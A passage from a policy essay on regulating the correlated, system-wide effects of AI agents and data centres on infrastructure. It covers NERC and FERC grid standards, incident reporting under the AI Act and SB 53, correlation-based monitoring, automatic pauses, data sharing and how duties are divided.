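| AI Act | Doubtful, since simple timers could cause the same surge | Possibly, if the danger is specific to advanced models | Possibly, since only capable models can replace the staff, but no one developer is the cause |
| Digital Services Act | No, since the agents are not a platform or search engine | Only if a very large platform or search engine is involved | Hardly, since none of the listed risks fits well |
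| SB 53 | No, since the models stay under control and commit no crime | No, since there is no single incident | No, since there is no incident at all |

Other laws, including those on product liability, traffic and electricity, still apply to harms outside these definitions. The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as safety components used in running road traffic or the electricity supply. Providers must monitor these systems after release and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. These duties are close to what a network assessment needs, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The rules also may not cover home chargers, even if a million of them together can make the grid fail, because a single charger is not obviously a safety component of the grid.

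### How electricity regulation moved from parts to the network

American electricity regulators have gone further, though slowly. When data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2024, NERC could investigate, but its mandatory standards applied to the companies that run the grid, not the data centres' owners. NERC first sent the grid companies recommendations, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

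*NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels, which requires board approval. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (NERC, 2026), lists seven actions. Grid companies had to acknowledge it within a week and report their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for failing to act.

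Several of the actions concern the network more than the single site. Planners should look for faults that would cause enough data centres to drop off the grid to push it outside its planning limits, and tell operators how much demand would be lost. They should also review a site again if it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, because the assumptions behind its original approval may no longer hold.

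The alert also recommends that, where possible, engineers run each new data centre at full load and at no load, then raise and lower its voltage by 10% with the computers installed and running. These tests would not reproduce the deep, repeated voltage dips of 2024, so planners also need the settings that determine what happens in a real fault.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, made the work compulsory on 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss so far. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file initial standards by 31 December. NERC had already planned to file by then, but the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". They also expected rules for registering data centres by that date and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

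The proposed standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). Patel reported that NERC submitted them to FERC in November, ahead of the December deadline. They become enforceable only after FERC approves them. More than two years have passed since the 2024 event, and the losses have grown.

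### What operators must disclose and model

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarises the drafts of August 2026:

| Who | Main duties in the drafts |
|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Disclose the settings that control when the site disconnects, rides through a fault and recovers. Disclose how much of the site is computing equipment and what it is for. Update the data at least every 13 months, and show that the computer model of the site matches the installed equipment |
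| Grid planner | Specify the modelling data needed, and study each new or significantly changed site, including its behaviour during faults |
| Grid operator | Specify the data needed to run the grid in real time, and keep a working line of communication with each site |
| Owner of the site's main transformer | Record electrical disturbances and supply the records on request |

Data-centre owners would also have to follow grid operators' instructions. With these disclosures, a planner could have compared the dip counters in Virginia with the line's reconnection schedule and found the conflict before a fault occurred.

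Owners need information from the utilities too. Savalia, the Amazon engineer, argues in POWER Magazine that utilities should publish these schedules for the lines that supply data centres. Savalia also describes guidance in Texas for planners who are unsure of a site's settings. They should assume that the site will disconnect when the voltage falls below 75% of normal for a fiftieth of a second, and stay off for the rest of the simulation. A site that documents a better response gets credit for it. A cautious default like this gives companies a reason to disclose their settings, since their site looks worse if they don't.

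However, the drafts deal mainly with procedures and leave requirements for data centres to stay connected during faults, known as ride-through, to later standards. As of August, NERC's working group was also preparing proposals that would require owners to report and investigate unexpected disconnections, and planners to study the loss of whole clusters. In November, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. Texas has had such requirements since August. Henry notes that they also limit how quickly a site may draw power again after a fault, and that NERC's working group recommends them as a starting point for the rest of the country.

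The registration threshold would miss groups of smaller sites that respond in the same way. The drafts cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, whereas NERC's proposal in May began at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. Thirty separate 49 MW sites with the same settings could drop 1,470 MW at once, about as much as in 2024, and none of their owners would have to register. A higher threshold spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork, and the sites that matter most are far above it. But because it applies to each site separately, it would also miss a million 7 kW home chargers. A rule for those would have to count the units that share a design or a controller.

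Monitoring the combined effects of AI systems would be harder for most other uses than for those that affect the electricity grid. Grid engineers can add up megawatts from any source, and one operator in each region is responsible for balancing supply and demand. Nobody has a comparable unit for adding the effects of a hiring model to those of a chatbot, and no comparable operator monitors the total.

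### Incident reports and their limits

Somebody also has to check whether the conditions of an approval are met once the system is in use. *Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system's effects after release. Its most familiar form is incident reports.

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives its signatories two days to report a disruption of infrastructure and ten days to report a death. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury.

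A jam like the one in San Francisco would probably not lead to a report under either law, even if the cars ran on a model the laws covered. No death was recorded, the streets cleared, and the cars stayed under control. The emergency crews, who noticed the harm first, are neither the developer nor its customer. Small harms in many places are even easier to miss. If a software update delays care for one urgent patient in each of 200 hospitals, each hospital may treat its case as a local mistake.

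Reports would be more useful if they covered near misses and recorded the same facts each time: the model and its version, the time, what triggered the problem, and the other systems involved. An analyst could then find, for example, that 200 delays began on the same morning. The analyst would also need to know how often people use the system, because 20 delays in 1,000 bookings is a much higher rate than 20 in a million.

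Few people currently examine anything larger than a single model. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which more than 100 specialists helped prepare, treated society's resilience as one part of controlling AI after release. When specialists from companies, governments and universities met in Singapore again in May 2026, they made it a separate priority because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They found that audits of whole systems and organisations were still uncommon, and that some work on managing groups of agents was still at the research stage. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies lack reasons to use the methods they have, as well as lacking better ones.

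### Measuring whether systems move together

Incident reports come after the harm. A regulator could get an earlier warning by measuring how strongly different systems' actions are correlated. Suppose each of N devices is active with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act alike. The typical deviation in the number of active devices is

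√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

For a million cars that each charge 10% of the time, the standard deviation of the number charging at once is 300 if they act independently, as in the stress-test example. With a correlation of only 0.01 between cars, it is about 30,000, a hundred times larger. Nobody comparing two households would notice a correlation that weak.

Data from ordinary days would still not show how the agents respond together to a storm warning. A regulator could send the same test warning to a copy of each company's agent and compare the responses. The test needs no customer data, and the regulator could repeat it after every major update. Finding out how customers react to the agents would still require records from real use.

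### Automatic pauses

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on it in time. Stock exchanges already pause trading automatically, and a grid operator could have a similar power over charging. Suppose the million cars start at random times over 30 minutes, so that demand rises by 0.23 GW a minute, and the reserve is 3 GW. If a pause on further charging triggers at 2 GW and takes four minutes to reach every car, demand peaks at

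2 + 4 × 0.23 ≈ 2.9 GW.

This is just within the reserve. If the signal took five minutes, it would come too late. If all the cars started in the same minute, even a one-minute delay would be too long for the pause to work. Automatic pauses therefore work best together with measures that slow the first response.

A pause can also do harm. Pausing a charger leaves a car with less charge, but a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance. If all the paused devices restart at the same moment, they repeat the surge, much as the German solar inverters could have switched on and off together. Designers have to decide what each device does during a pause, how the devices restart, and who can override the pause for a household with medical equipment.

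### Who holds the data and what blocks sharing

Developers know where each version of a model runs, at least when customers reach it through the developer's servers. Deployers, the companies and institutions that use a system, know the setting and see more of the results than developers do. Hospitals, grid operators and emergency services record the harm, often without knowing that AI played a part. Someone has to combine the records of all three groups to see a pattern.

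Companies have reasons not to share safety information. Waymo cited trade secrets when the state asked how many of its cars had stalled. A report of a near miss can become evidence in a lawsuit, and conversations with a chatbot contain private information. Rivals who exchange detailed plans may break competition law, which exists partly to stop sellers from coordinating prices.

A neutral body can remove some of these obstacles. NERC collects grid companies' answers to its alert, protects confidential information and gives FERC a combined report without names. SB 53 likewise keeps incident reports out of public records and provides for annual anonymised summaries. But too much confidentiality would leave outsiders as dependent on official accounts as San Francisco was on Waymo's. Totals are enough for many purposes. For example, a grid operator needs to know how many megawatts a company's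 chargers are using every minute, but not whose cars are charging.

Sharing safety information can also benefit the companies. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that competing aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus collaborate on safety information and standards. Such collaboration works best when an accident hurts the reputation of the whole industry. A company that gains customers when a rival's product fails has less reason to warn the rival.

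### Dividing the duties

The case for leaving most duties with deployers and sector regulators is strong. A hospital knows how many test orders its laboratory can handle, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model would have to guess for thousands of customers and might forbid useful applications to protect itself. Sector regulators already have engineers, inspectors and legal powers. They can also regulate a hazard whatever its cause, whereas a law that covered only AI would leave out ordinary timers, even though a million of them could cause the same blackout as AI-controlled devices. NERC's proposed standards, for example, cover large data centres whether or not they run AI.

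This arrangement is weak because deployers often cannot change what they have bought. Savalia writes that some of the changes data centres need involve suppliers' firmware that was never designed for such adjustment. The proposed standards put duties on the site's owner, who may have to wait for the supplier to make the changes. A small clinic has even less influence over the developer of a language model. Regulators also see only their own sector. If a hospital's scheduling software and a bank's payment checks depend on the same model, the developer may be the only party that knows both would fail together.

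That is a good reason to give developers a few specific duties. They could warn important customers before an update that changes a model's behaviour, release it to a small share of users first, and keep the previous version available in case something goes wrong. They could also tell regulators in confidence which essential services rely on the same model. These duties would not require developers to predict everything that customers will do. A gradual release would delay urgent security repairs, so the rules would need an exception for those.

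These duties work poorly for models that anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot see who uses them and cannot withdraw or update the copies. Deployers and sector regulators then have to do more of the work, even though they know less about what the copies have in common.

The specialists who met in Singapore in 2026 concluded that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are reliable and secure. But if everyone shares responsibility, each may leave the work to the others, as the programmers did in the experiments with teams of agents. So for each joint limit, the law should name one authority that can see the total and enforce the limit. In the home-energy example, a grid regulator could divide the 3 GW reserve between two companies, allowing each to add 1.5 GW of demand, or about 214,000 cars charging at once. Each company could then test its fleet against its own limit,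 and the regulator could change the limits when a third company entered the market.

This works because the harm has a measurable limit and an obvious regulator, both of which the slow loss of skills lacks. Auditors could require an office to keep enough trained clerks to operate without its software, but no sector regulator is responsible for whether society as a whole still trains them.
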